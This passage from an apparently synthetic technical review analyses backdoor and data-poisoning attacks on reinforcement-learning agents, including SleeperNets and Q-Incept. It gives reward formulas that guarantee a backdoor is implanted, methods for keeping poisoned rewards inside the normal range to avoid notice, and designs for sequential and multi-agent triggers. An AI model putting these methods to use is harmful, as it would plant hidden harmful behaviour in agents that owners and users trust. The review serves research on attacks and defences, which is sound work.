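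When Ma and colleagues switched this adjustment off, the average attack success rate in the simulated robot tasks fell from 0.888 to 0.011, while normal performance rose from 0.897 to 0.986. These averages include agents with several triggers. The starting reward was evidently too small for the robots to learn the backdoor, so most of the benefit came from raising it.

### Half Cheetah and CartPole

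The results for Half Cheetah, a running robot with six driven joints, show the conflict between trigger reliability and normal performance. The TW method in the table marks an agent so that its owner can later prove ownership.

| Reward rule | Reward for the target action | Normal performance | Attack success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | The smallest positive reward in the task | 0.971 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
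| TrojDRL | 1, with −1 for any other action | 0.658 | 0.952 | 0.777 |
| TW | The normal reward plus 10 | 0.311 | 0.949 | 0.426 |
| UNIDOOR | Adjusted during training | 0.844 | 0.970 | 0.895 |

The smallest positive reward in Half Cheetah is probably close to zero, because the reward depends on how fast the robot runs. The agent learned its task under BadRL's rule but ignored the trigger. TrojDRL's rule implanted the backdoor but reduced the agent's normal performance by about a third. TW's rule reduced it by more than two thirds without making the attack more successful. Once the agent reliably takes the target action, a larger reward apparently only harms normal performance. TW's rule also has no penalty, unlike TrojDRL's, so reward size may not explain the whole difference.

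UNIDOOR's agents did better than TrojDRL's on both measures, so a backdoor as reliable as TrojDRL's can be trained with a smaller loss of performance. But UNIDOOR's agents scored about 13 percentage points lower than the agents that never learned the backdoor.

Adjusting the reward did not always give the best result. In Bipedal Walker, TrojDRL's fixed reward had a combined score of 0.896, compared with 0.827 for UNIDOOR. TW also scored slightly higher in Pendulum. Across all 13 combinations of task and training algorithm, UNIDOOR had an average combined score of 0.861, compared with 0.584 for the next best rule. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

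Almost every rule worked in CartPole. Normal performance was at least 0.965 under all five rules, and attack success was at least 0.821. BadRL's rule, which failed completely in Half Cheetah, had an attack success rate of 0.980. CartPole's smallest positive reward is 1, the same as TrojDRL's fixed reward, and the two rules had identical results in this task.

The lowest attack success rate, 0.821, came from a rule from Ashcraft and Karra that makes a negative reward positive when the agent takes the target action and leaves all other rewards unchanged. CartPole has no negative rewards, so the rule never changed any. Its success rate isn't far above the 0.75 estimated earlier for an agent without a backdoor. The agents may have learned something from the other changes to their training records, but the result is little evidence of how well the rule works.

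These comparisons cover only the reward rules, which Ma and colleagues separated from the rest of each original method, including the way BadRL tunes its trigger and chooses when to poison. In *TooBadRL*, Li and colleagues tested the complete methods on Half Cheetah. With PPO, BadRL had a normal performance of 0.984 and an attack success rate of 0.702, so the zero success rate for its reward rule doesn't mean that BadRL fails in this task. TrojDRL and TW again combined high attack success with low normal performance (0.599 and 0.402). This supports the pattern in the table, although the two studies share an author and *TooBadRL* contains several numerical errors.

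### Why no fixed reward works everywhere

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that an attacker who uses a fixed backdoor reward can't achieve both a reliable trigger and normal performance in every task. They use two small examples, one for each aim.

In the first, the target action ends the episode, while the other action keeps it going. Suppose the agent is in a triggered state and the attacker gives a reward of $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for the other. If $V$ is the return the agent can expect after continuing, the target action is worth $c$ and the other action $-c + \gamma V$. The agent will ignore the trigger whenever

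$$\gamma V > 2c .$$

For any fixed $c$, some task has future rewards large enough to meet this condition. In Rathbun and colleagues' example, every later step also earns $c$, and they find that the attack fails when $\gamma$ is above one half. Their formula doesn't discount the first of these later rewards. Discounting it in the usual way raises the limit to two thirds but doesn't change the conclusion.

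The second example concerns normal performance. An agent can reach a goal by a short path or by one that takes an extra step. It should take the short path, because a later reward counts for less. But if the agent has learned the backdoor, every triggered state earns it a reward of $c$, and the longer path has one more state in which the trigger might appear. If the trigger appears in a share $\beta$ of the states and the goal is worth $F$, the longer path is better when

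$$\beta c > (1-\gamma)F .$$

In the published example, the backdoor reward equals the goal reward. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the agent takes the longer path if the attacker poisons more than 1% of the states. If the backdoor reward were ten times the goal reward, poisoning 0.1% would be enough.

Extending the example shows why a more reliable backdoor can do more damage. If the agent takes the target action with probability $q$, it earns an average of $(2q-1)c$ in a triggered state, which is zero when $q$ is one half and $c$ when $q$ is 1. The agent therefore has no incentive to seek out triggered states until it has begun to learn the backdoor, and the incentive then grows as the backdoor becomes more reliable.

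This does little harm in CartPole, where the agent is supposed to keep the episode going anyway. In MountainCar, the agent should finish as soon as possible, and the extra reward weakens that incentive. This may partly explain why TW's rule, with its bonus of 10, had an attack success rate of 1.000 in MountainCar but a normal performance of only 0.497.

### A reward that depends on what follows

SleeperNets avoids both problems by including the agent's expected future in the backdoor reward. If the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state and reaches the state $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

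$$r^{\dagger} = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{\dagger}] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action $a^{\dagger}$ and 0 for any other. The agent judges an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives

$$r^{\dagger} + \gamma V(s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{\dagger}] .$$

The attacker's reward cancels out the value of future rewards, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action 0, however harmful the target action really is. In the earlier example, the target action ends the episode and the other action has a future worth 99. The attacker gives a reward of 1 for the target action and −99 for the other, so their totals are 1 and 0.

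The attacker also corrects the reward for the step before the trigger appears. If $\tilde{s}$ is the triggered state and $s$ the normal state it replaced, the earlier reward $r$ becomes

$$r - \gamma V(\tilde{s}) + \gamma V(s) .$$

This removes whatever the agent would gain or lose by entering a triggered state, so a longer path no longer has an advantage.

With these rewards, Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. In all other states, it is optimal if and only if it would also be optimal without the attack. The proof rests on several assumptions:

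- Triggered states can never arise naturally.
- Every triggered state comes from exactly one normal state.
- The attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy.
- The training algorithm finds an optimal policy.
- The attacker can write rewards of any size.

Most of the triggers described so far break the second assumption. Writing −4.8 over the cart's position erases the true position, so states that differ only in position become the same triggered state. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because the attacker sees the normal state before adding the trigger. That seems reasonable, but the proof as written doesn't cover such a trigger. It does cover the trigger in their Bitcoin trading task, which is an added variable that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

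The third assumption can only be met approximately. After an episode ends, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step. This estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single episode. Whether the agent finds an optimal policy depends on the network and the length of training, so the theorem guarantees success only in the limit.

Rathbun and colleagues compared the attack with versions of TrojDRL and BadRL in six tasks. The table leaves out BadRL, whose attack success rate was below 71% in every task except Breakout. Normal performance here is the agent's return as a percentage of a clean agent's return, with a maximum of 100%.

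| Task | SleeperNets: attack success | SleeperNets: normal performance | TrojDRL: attack success | TrojDRL: normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |

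In Car Racing, TrojDRL with a smaller fixed reward had an attack success rate of 18.1% and a normal performance of 96.2%. Doubling the reward raised attack success to 73.0% but cut normal performance to 26.6%. SleeperNets had no such loss in normal performance. When Rathbun and colleagues removed the term for the agent's future from SleeperNets' backdoor reward, its attack success in this task fell from 100% to 22.3%, so the improvement over a fixed reward came largely from that term.

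The comparison's design somewhat favours SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues report the best result for each attack, but they tried six settings per task for SleeperNets and two for each other attack. They also used a version of TrojDRL that can't replace the agent's actions and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. In Safety Car, SleeperNets' normal performance ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% depending on the settings, and individual runs varied widely, so its 15-percentage-point lead over TrojDRL is uncertain. Its lead in Car Racing is too large for these problems to explain.

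### Keeping rewards within the normal range

A reward of −99 stands out in a task whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1. In Qbert, which has this range, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. As the comparison of target actions showed, SleeperNets often fails when all rewards must stay within the normal range. It failed in Highway Merge even though the attacker could poison 20 times the share of training steps allowed in the unrestricted test.

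The inception attack, which Rathbun and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, solves this by relabelling good actions in the training records as the target action. In the example with a future worth 99, the target action now seems to lead to that future as well. With an added reward of 1, it is worth

$$1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 100$$

and the other action 99. The target action wins by the same margin as with SleeperNets, and no reward lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

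Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees for this approach. They again assume that triggered states never arise naturally and that each comes from exactly one normal state. The attacker no longer needs large rewards but has to know the best action in every state.

The practical version, Q-Incept, uses a second network to estimate this from the agent's normal experience. It favors steps in which the agent's action was much better or much worse than average. The attacker uses the better steps to make the target action look good. In the worse steps, the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the recorded action, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad outcomes.

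Q-Incept departs from the theory in a way that could affect normal performance. It always replaces the reward with the highest or lowest seen so far, then corrects the previous step's reward, as SleeperNets does. But the corrected reward must also stay within the normal range. If the previous reward is already at the limit, the attacker can't make the full correction, and the backdoor partly affects normal states.

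The results show little sign of such damage. Rathbun and colleagues tested two levels of poisoning in seven tasks. Attack success was 100% at both levels in three of them (Qbert, Breakout and Safety Car). The table shows the other four, with the agent's score on its own task in the last two columns. Higher scores are better, including in CAGE-2, a network-defense task where scores are negative.

| Task | Attack success, less poisoning | Attack success, more poisoning | Score, less poisoning | Score, more poisoning |
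|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger | 89.5% | 100% | 437.9 | 392.3 |
| Pacman | 60.1% | 100% | 457.1 | 583.0 |
| CAGE-2 | 30.6% | 93.2% | −44.2 | −45.5 |
| Highway Merge | 53.0% | 61.6% | 14.90 | 14.85 |

As attack success rose, scores fell by about 10% in Frogger, rose in Pacman and hardly changed in the other two tasks. The rise in Pacman may be due to chance, because scores there varied so much between runs, but the four tasks show no general pattern of loss.

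Comparing different attacks gives similar results. In Highway Merge at the higher poisoning level, SleeperNets and TrojDRL almost never produced the target action, so their agents' scores of 15.14 and 15.11 should be close to those of agents without a working backdoor. Q-Incept's agents scored about 2% lower there, but in CAGE-2 they scored higher than the agents of both other attacks.

Highway Merge remained the hardest task, and its results varied widely between runs. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a task's design could itself offer some protection against backdoors.

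All these methods require write access to the agent's rewards, which some attackers, such as the developer of a simulator, don't have.

### Does it help to wait?

Poisoning an agent early in training may keep it from learning its task, so an attacker might do better to let it learn the task first. In *TooBadRL*, Li and colleagues poisoned an agent in Hopper, the one-legged robot, from the start of training. The attack success rate rose quickly, but normal performance stayed near zero throughout.

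Li and colleagues therefore delay poisoning in their own method. The attacker measures the agent's score at regular intervals and uses a statistical test to compare the latest group of scores with the previous group. When the test finds no significant difference, the attacker concludes that the agent has learned its task and starts poisoning. In the main comparison, Hopper agents trained with PPO had a normal performance of 0.941 and an attack success rate of 0.983. Li and colleagues had also optimised the trigger in these agents, so these results can't be attributed to the delay alone.

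The test can mislead the attacker because scores can also be flat before learning begins. An untrained MountainCar agent may go thousands of steps without reaching the goal, and its scores would then show no improvement. Having too few scores can also hide improvement. With five pairs of scores, the usual two-sided test can't reach 5% significance even if every score has improved, so the attacker would start poisoning at the first opportunity.

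UNIDOOR also waits, but only for the first few episodes or until the agent first makes progress. Ma and colleagues tested this delay by removing it. The averages again include agents with several triggers.

| Group of tasks | Normal performance, with delay | Normal performance, without | Attack success, with delay | Attack success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (CartPole and five others) | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.855 | 0.854 |
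| PyBullet (simulated robots) | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Multi-agent tasks | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.174 |

The delay made no difference in Gym and slightly worsened both attack success and normal performance for the robots. It helped only in the multi-agent tasks, where removing it lowered attack success and improved normal performance. Ma and colleagues say the delay helps by keeping the backdoor from taking over, but that can't be the reason, because removing it would then have raised attack success and harmed normal performance.

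A more likely explanation is that the attacker uses the delay to gather information. In UNIDOOR, the first backdoor reward depends on the rewards the agent earns during the delay. Without it, the attacker may have started with a reward so unsuitable that later adjustments couldn't make up for it.

The robot tasks in UNIDOOR include Hopper, where Li and colleagues saw normal performance collapse after early poisoning. The size of the backdoor reward may explain the difference. Li and colleagues describe their reward as very large, while UNIDOOR's starts low and rises only if the backdoor lags behind. Early poisoning may do lasting damage only when the reward is large. An experiment that varied both timing and reward size in the same task would test this.

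### Altering a finished agent

An attacker who downloads a trained agent and adds a backdoor is poisoning it as late as possible. In the six Gym tasks, agents with a single UNIDOOR backdoor had an average normal performance of 0.970 when poisoned during their original training and 0.987 when poisoned after it. But UNIDOOR's combined score was lower for the agents poisoned after training, at 0.777 compared with 0.897.

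| Task | Attack success, original training | Attack success, finished agent | Combined score, original training | Combined score, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Acrobot | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.929 | 0.823 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.913 | 0.711 | 0.932 | 0.714 |
| MountainCar | 0.726 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.864 |
| Pendulum | 0.821 | 0.866 | 0.899 | 0.928 |
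| Bipedal Walker | 0.891 | 0.333 | 0.827 | 0.333 |

The drop is 12 percentage points when measured on the same six tasks. Ma and colleagues report 8.4 points because they compare these six tasks with an average that also includes the robot and multi-agent tasks.

They attribute it to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn as it trains. This fits Bipedal Walker, where normal performance rose from 0.880 to 1.000 while most attempts to implant the backdoor failed. But the combined score improved in three of the six tasks, and Bipedal Walker accounts for about two thirds of the average drop. The Bipedal Walker result comes from only six agents, with three training runs for each of two backdoor designs.

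Plasticity might matter more in difficult tasks, or Bipedal Walker might be a special case. Finished agents are evidently not always difficult to attack. Dai and colleagues had success rates close to 100% when they altered finished robot agents to apply maximum torque, although those agents used a different kind of network and had learned from recorded episodes.

### Is the trade-off a law?

When the trigger also arises in normal operation and the target action is harmful there, no training method can avoid the conflict between trigger reliability and normal performance, as the overlap estimate showed.

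When the trigger can't arise naturally, the theorems for SleeperNets and the inception attack show that a single policy can achieve both aims perfectly. But these theorems assume that the policy can store a separate action for every state. A real network uses the same parameters for all states, and the networks in UNIDOOR's PPO experiments had only 64 units per hidden layer. A network that small might be unable to represent both behaviours well, or it might need more training than it received.

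Either limitation, or a reward that was still far from ideal, could explain why UNIDOOR's Half Cheetah agents lost some normal performance even with an adaptive reward. If larger networks or longer training reduced the loss, the limits of the network or the training would be the likely cause. None of these studies varied network size to test this.

The experiments show that much of the loss comes from the attacker's method. Raising a fixed reward made the backdoor more reliable but the agent worse at its task. SleeperNets, however, outperformed TrojDRL on both measures in four of six tasks and matched TrojDRL's normal performance in the other two. A poor score may therefore be a sign of a crude attack, but even a perfect score doesn't let the agent's owner rule out a backdoor that works every time.

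## What changes when several triggers are combined?

Papers use the word "multiple" for several different designs. An attacker can combine triggers in four ways:

| Design | Example | The agent should take the target action when |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-variable trigger | One trigger sets a lander's position and angle together | All the values are present at once |
| Multiple backdoors | A false position means "do nothing", a false angle means "fire main engine" | Either value is present, and the value decides the action |
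| Several triggers for one action | In Pendulum, a false angle reading or a false turning speed both mean "maximum right torque" | At least one of the values is present |
| Sequential trigger | An opponent stands still for ten steps | The observations have followed the pattern |

*UNIDOOR* lists some separate backdoors together in a single entry, which can make them look like one combined trigger. One Lunar Lander entry gives variables 0 and 4, the values 1.5 and 3.14, and the actions "do nothing" and "fire main engine". These are two backdoors, one triggered by a position of 1.5 and the other by an angle of 3.14, because the lander can take only one action per step. A Pendulum entry confirms this reading, because it sets the same variable to both 8 and −8, which a single trigger couldn't do at once.

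Ma and colleagues write one trigger at a time into a state, so the agent never trains on two together. They don't define what the agent should do if both appear.

The designs also differ in how often they activate by accident. Suppose two conditions each hold in 1% of normal steps, independently of each other. A trigger that requires both will occur in 0.01% of steps, while at least one of two separate triggers will occur in 1.99%. Joining conditions therefore lowers $p$ in the overlap estimate, and adding triggers raises it. Real state variables are rarely independent, so these figures show only the direction of the change, not its size.

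### One trigger that sets several variables

In *TooBadRL*, Li and colleagues ranked the state variables by their influence on the policy and then compared three triggers. The first trigger set only the most influential variable, the second set the top half, and the third set all of them. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Task | Normal performance: one | Half | All | Attack success: one | Half | All |
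|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| Pendulum | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.982 |

In Hopper, setting every variable instead of one raised attack success from 0.967 to 0.982 but lowered normal performance from 1.000 to 0.958. Attack success also rose and normal performance also fell in Bipedal Walker and Pendulum. The single-variable trigger had the best combined score in all four tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger triggers disturb the state too much.

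These differences are small. In Hopper, the one-variable method's normal performance was only 0.941 in *TooBadRL*'s main comparison, so two measurements of the same method differ by more than the effect of adding variables. The results suggest that extra variables bring little benefit, but are too uncertain to show that they do harm.

Setting all the variables is also an unusual case. If the attacker overwrites the whole state, then

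$$\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta) = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_D) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

and the agent receives exactly the same input whatever is really happening. It only has to learn one action for one state, which should be easy. The network that estimates future rewards has a harder job, because it must give a single estimate for situations that turn out very differently. This could make training noisier and may explain some of the lost performance.

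The comparison doesn't show whether the agent needs all the trigger values. During poisoning, the values always appear together, so nothing teaches the agent to ignore a state that contains only some of them. It could learn to respond to one value and disregard the rest. To check this, Li and colleagues would have had to test the agent on parts of the trigger.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in simulated driving, using other vehicles' movements as the trigger. In one example, two cars overtake the victim's car at the same time, and the victim suddenly turns left. The attacker alters recorded driving data that the victim's developer later uses for training.

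Chen and colleagues wrote the trigger as a joint condition on both cars:

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\,\bigl(\text{car } i \text{ is in region } R_i\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in this time window" and $\bigwedge$ means that the condition must hold for both cars. But an agent trained only on normal driving and complete triggers also turned left when a single car passed, because its sensor readings were very similar in the two cases. Chen and colleagues had to add recordings of near misses, such as a single car passing, in which the victim kept driving correctly. Ashcraft and colleagues had used a similar remedy for wall colours that resembled their trigger.

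An agent must learn the whole combination for a multi-variable trigger to activate only rarely in normal operation. Otherwise, the trigger may activate almost as often as its most common part appears.

### Several triggers, each with its own action

Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR with two to four triggers in one agent. Its average combined score was 0.730, compared with 0.861 for single backdoors. Most of the drop came from the four multi-agent settings, where the average calculated from the published tables fell from 0.773 to 0.406. In the nine single-agent tasks, it fell only from 0.900 to 0.874. The multi-agent settings are two games, Predator-prey and WorldCom, each with two training algorithms (DDPG and MADDPG).

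| Task | Attack success: one backdoor | Several | Combined score: one backdoor | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Acrobot | 0.885 | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.913 | 0.846 | 0.932 | 0.883 |
| MountainCar | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| Pendulum | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.899 | 0.852 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.891 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Hopper | 0.846 | 0.656 | 0.831 | 0.634 |
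| Reacher (a robot arm) | 0.985 | 0.917 | 0.988 | 0.957 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Predator-prey, DDPG | 0.782 | 0.490 | 0.799 | 0.600 |
| WorldCom, DDPG | 0.976 | 0.049 | 0.944 | 0.093 |
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | 0.623 | 0.188 | 0.648 | 0.262 |
| WorldCom, MADDPG | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.699 | 0.667 |

Most of the change comes from a few results. WorldCom with DDPG accounts for half of the total loss, although it is one design with three training runs. Among the single-agent tasks, Hopper had by far the largest drop, from 0.831 to 0.634. The average of the other eight hardly changes (0.908 and 0.905).

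The combined score rose in five of the nine single-agent tasks, but this doesn't mean that adding triggers helped. The rise in CartPole was negligible. In Bipedal Walker and Half Cheetah, attack success fell and the score rose only because normal performance was higher.

The rise in Acrobot probably comes from a change of triggers. The single backdoors use six triggers, one for each state variable, while the combined design uses three of them. It leaves out both cosine triggers, whose value of 1 occurs at the start of every episode, and keeps two triggers that use a speed at the simulator's limit. The remaining triggers may be easier to learn. In nearly all the other tasks, the combined designs use the same triggers as the single ones, in equal proportions.

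MountainCar's combined score rose because of how the scores are averaged, even though both normal performance (0.990 to 0.987) and attack success (0.726 to 0.714) fell slightly. Suppose normal performance is perfect, and one trigger always works while another never does. If each trigger is in a separate agent, the combined scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.50. If both are in one agent, its attack success rate is 0.5 and its combined score is 0.67, although the triggers work exactly as well as before.

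Attack success in the nine single-agent tasks fell by 5 percentage points on average, from 0.891 to 0.841. This is about twice the drop in the combined score, so the combined score understates the loss in attack success. Normal performance rose slightly, from 0.942 to 0.956, so adding triggers did not make these agents worse at their tasks.

### Is there too little poisoning to go round?

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to there being fewer poisoned examples for each pair of trigger and action. The attacker poisons the same number of transitions as before but cycles through the pairs, so each pair gets half as many examples with two triggers and a quarter as many with four.

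This explanation is plausible, but some of their own results don't fit it. In another experiment on the six Gym tasks, they cut the number of poisoned transitions to a quarter and saw only minor changes in performance, so halving the examples for each trigger should matter little in these tasks. CartPole is consistent with this, since it lost no attack success even though one of its five combined designs has four triggers. Lunar Lander has the same mix of designs but lost some attack success, so the number of triggers can't be the only factor.

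The evidence from Hopper is stronger. With TrojDRL's fixed reward, attack success was 0.995 for single backdoors and 0.992 for two in one agent. With TW's larger reward, it was 0.994 and 0.982. All the methods used the same amount of poisoning, so that amount was enough to teach an agent both trigger-action pairs. UNIDOOR's drop in Hopper more likely comes from how it sets the backdoor reward.

One possible cause is that UNIDOOR's published algorithm keeps a single estimate of attack success and a single backdoor reward for all triggers. Ma and colleagues found that a reward that suits one design can fail for another. An agent that always obeys one trigger and ignores the other has an estimated success rate of 50%, which doesn't show which trigger needs a larger reward. Keeping a separate estimate and reward for each trigger would test this explanation.

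The multi-agent results may show such one-sided learning. For WorldCom with MADDPG, normal performance was 1.000, attack success was 0.500 and the combined score was 0.667. The combined score is so close to the harmonic mean of the two averages that all three runs must have had a success rate near one half. The simplest explanation is that every agent learned only one of its two triggers.

WorldCom with DDPG is different because the agents learned neither trigger. They had perfect normal performance and almost no attack success. Agents in multi-agent tasks showed the same pattern on average when Ma and colleagues switched off the reward adjustment, so the reward may have stayed too low here too. Another possible cause is too few examples per trigger, which can't be ruled out because the experiment that reduced the amount of poisoning didn't include multi-agent tasks.

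Ma and colleagues also added several backdoors to agents that had already finished training. They report that the combined score was 4.2 percentage points higher than when they poisoned the original training, and conclude that the instability caused by several backdoors matters more than the network's reduced ability to learn. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion because, like their comparison for single backdoors, it sets the six Gym tasks against an average over all tasks. On the six Gym tasks alone, the finished agents had a lower combined score (0.772 compared with 0.893) and lower attack success (0.688 compared with 0.840).

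In finished Bipedal Walker agents, attack success was 0.333 with either one or two backdoors, but the combined score rose from 0.333 with one to 0.444 with two. The two-backdoor figures are consistent with three agents given two triggers each, where two agents each learned one trigger and the third learned none. Two of the six attempts would then have succeeded, the same rate as with single backdoors, so adding a second trigger would not have made either one harder to implant.

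None of these experiments separately measures the effect of using several triggers for one action. UNIDOOR includes one such design, the Pendulum example in the first table, but averages its result with those of three other designs. An attacker might choose this design in order to use whichever sensor they can reach. It could also be easier to learn than a design with a separate action for each trigger, because a network that confuses the two triggers still takes the target action.

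### Why a trigger spread over time needs memory

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues call a trigger instant if it is present in a single step and sequential if it extends over several. An agent without memory can't recognise a sequential trigger. Suppose the trigger in CartPole is a position reading of −1 followed by 1 at the next step. At the second step, the agent receives only an ordinary state with a position of 1, so it must respond as it would if the first reading had never occurred.

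Some networks carry information from one step to the next in a hidden state $h_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

An agent with memory can act differently after two histories that end in the same observation. Alternatively, the agent can receive its last few observations as a single input, which turns a short sequence into an ordinary pattern. An agent without memory can also respond to traces of the past in its surroundings, such as a door left open by an earlier event.

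The agent may also have to remember the trigger after it ends, like the agents that Dai and colleagues made repeat a target action.

An early study of sequential triggers, *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), tested an agent that assigns cloud computing jobs to machines. The trigger was a set of conditions on a sequence of observations, and the attacker could control how long its effect lasted. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 97.5% and an accuracy of 97.8% on clean data. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with normal performance, which is measured by reward.

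### BackdooRL: an opponent's behaviour as the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to games between two simulated bodies, either four-legged "ants" or humanoids. The attacker controls the opponent and activates the backdoor through the opponent's movements, without touching the victim's sensors. This policy-level backdoor switches the victim to a policy intended to make it lose.

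The attack uses a type of network called an LSTM, which has a hidden state as described above. Its memory fades over time and lasts at most a few hundred steps. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted the victim to lose quickly, before it forgot the trigger. They trained a separate agent to maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t (c - r_t), \qquad c < 0,$$

where $r_t$ is the normal reward. Reversing the reward teaches the agent to lose, and the constant penalty $c$ encourages it to do so quickly. It lost in 12 to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

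Next, they wrote a program that played normally until the trigger appeared and then handed control to the losing agent. They recorded its games and trained the LSTM to imitate its actions. The program had information about when the opponent was showing the trigger, but the recordings did not include it, so the LSTM had to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

The trigger in the main tests was standing still for a number of steps. Each game had 1,000 trials.

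| Game | Victim wins: no trigger | Trigger | Victim loses: no trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim's win rate was 17 to 37 percentage points lower with the trigger. Its loss rate rose in only three of the four environments, although Wang and colleagues say that it lost more games. In the fourth, Run to Goal with humanoids, its loss rate fell from 52.2% to 20.8% because 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie, so an attacker who wanted to win would have done better without the trigger.

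Without the trigger, the victim performed about as well as a clean agent in the first three games. In Sumo it won 28.1% of games, compared with 35.5% for a clean agent. A gap this large over 1,000 games is unlikely to be due to chance, so the backdoor probably made the victim worse at Sumo.

Longer triggers worked better overall. In Run to Goal with ants, the victim won 40.9% of games after a trigger of 5 steps, 31.7% after 10 and 5.0% after 100. In You Shall Not Pass, where one humanoid tries to run past another, it won 27.8%, 19.9% and 0%. But the losing agent in You Shall Not Pass lost after about 63 steps on average, so a trigger of 100 steps can last for the whole game. Results for the longest triggers are therefore weak evidence of how well the victim remembers a trigger that has ended. Short triggers test this better, and they had weaker effects in most games.

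Wang and colleagues compared the victim with clean agents in normal games but didn't show the trigger to a clean agent. A motionless opponent should be easier to beat, which suggests the backdoor caused the victim's losses. But clean agents can also play badly against an opponent that behaves in an unfamiliar way, so the exact size of the backdoor's effect is uncertain.

### Finite-memory triggers

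A trigger can have memory even if the agent has none. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the agent chooses each action from its current state alone, while the trigger is a small program that monitors the agent and determines when to disturb its surroundings. This is a broader use of "trigger" than usual, because the program changes the effects of the agent's actions rather than its observations.

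The program has a finite set of memory states. When it receives an observation $o$, it moves from its current memory state $q$ to a new one,

$$q' = \delta(q, o),$$

and then uses $q'$ to choose between normal conditions and one of several disturbances. (Here $\delta$ is the rule for updating the memory, not a trigger value.) The attacker sees only part of what is happening, so past observations can help to work out where the agent is. In the experiment, the memory held the most recent observations up to a fixed number.

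The test used a robot on a 6-by-6 grid. The robot received a reward of 20 for reaching one kind of target, 2 for reaching another and −10 for falling into a trap. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped to each side 10% of the time. At each step, the attacker had an 80% chance of seeing the robot's position and could change the chance of slipping to each side to 0 or 30%.

The attacker designed the robot's policy and the trigger together. The policy had to achieve at least 80% of the best possible return under normal conditions, so that it would pass a test. Within that constraint, the attacker chose a policy that was vulnerable to the disturbances. Its return was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

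Much of this damage would have occurred without a specially prepared policy. When the attacker had to supply a policy with the best possible return, the trigger still reduced that return to 7.67. The best possible return is at least 13.49, so the disturbances alone lowered it by at least 5.8. Preparing the policy lowered the triggered return by a further 6.4, but also caused some loss of normal performance.

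The disturbances also exceeded the study's limit for a stealthy attack, which allows no transition probability to change by more than 0.2. Raising the chance of slipping to each side from 10% to 30% is within this limit, but it lowers the chance of moving as intended from 80% to 40%, a change of 0.4. An owner who recorded the robot's movements could therefore notice the attack after fewer movements than the limit implies.

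The experiment doesn't show how much the trigger's memory contributed, because it doesn't test a trigger without memory or compare memories of different lengths. A longer memory would also be harder to optimise. With 36 squares and the possibility of seeing nothing, a memory of up to two observations already has 1,407 possible states, and the attacker needs to choose a response for each.

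## Do the findings carry over to simulated walking robots and real machines?

Hopper and Half Cheetah exist in both the PyBullet and MuJoCo physics simulators, but with different sensor readings and rewards. Ma and colleagues ran both robots, along with the robot arm Reacher, in PyBullet, so that is where they found the trade-off between a reliable trigger and normal performance in Half Cheetah. Li and colleagues appear to have used PyBullet too, while many other studies use MuJoCo. None of these studies runs the same attack on the same robot in both simulators, so it is unclear how much the choice of simulator matters.

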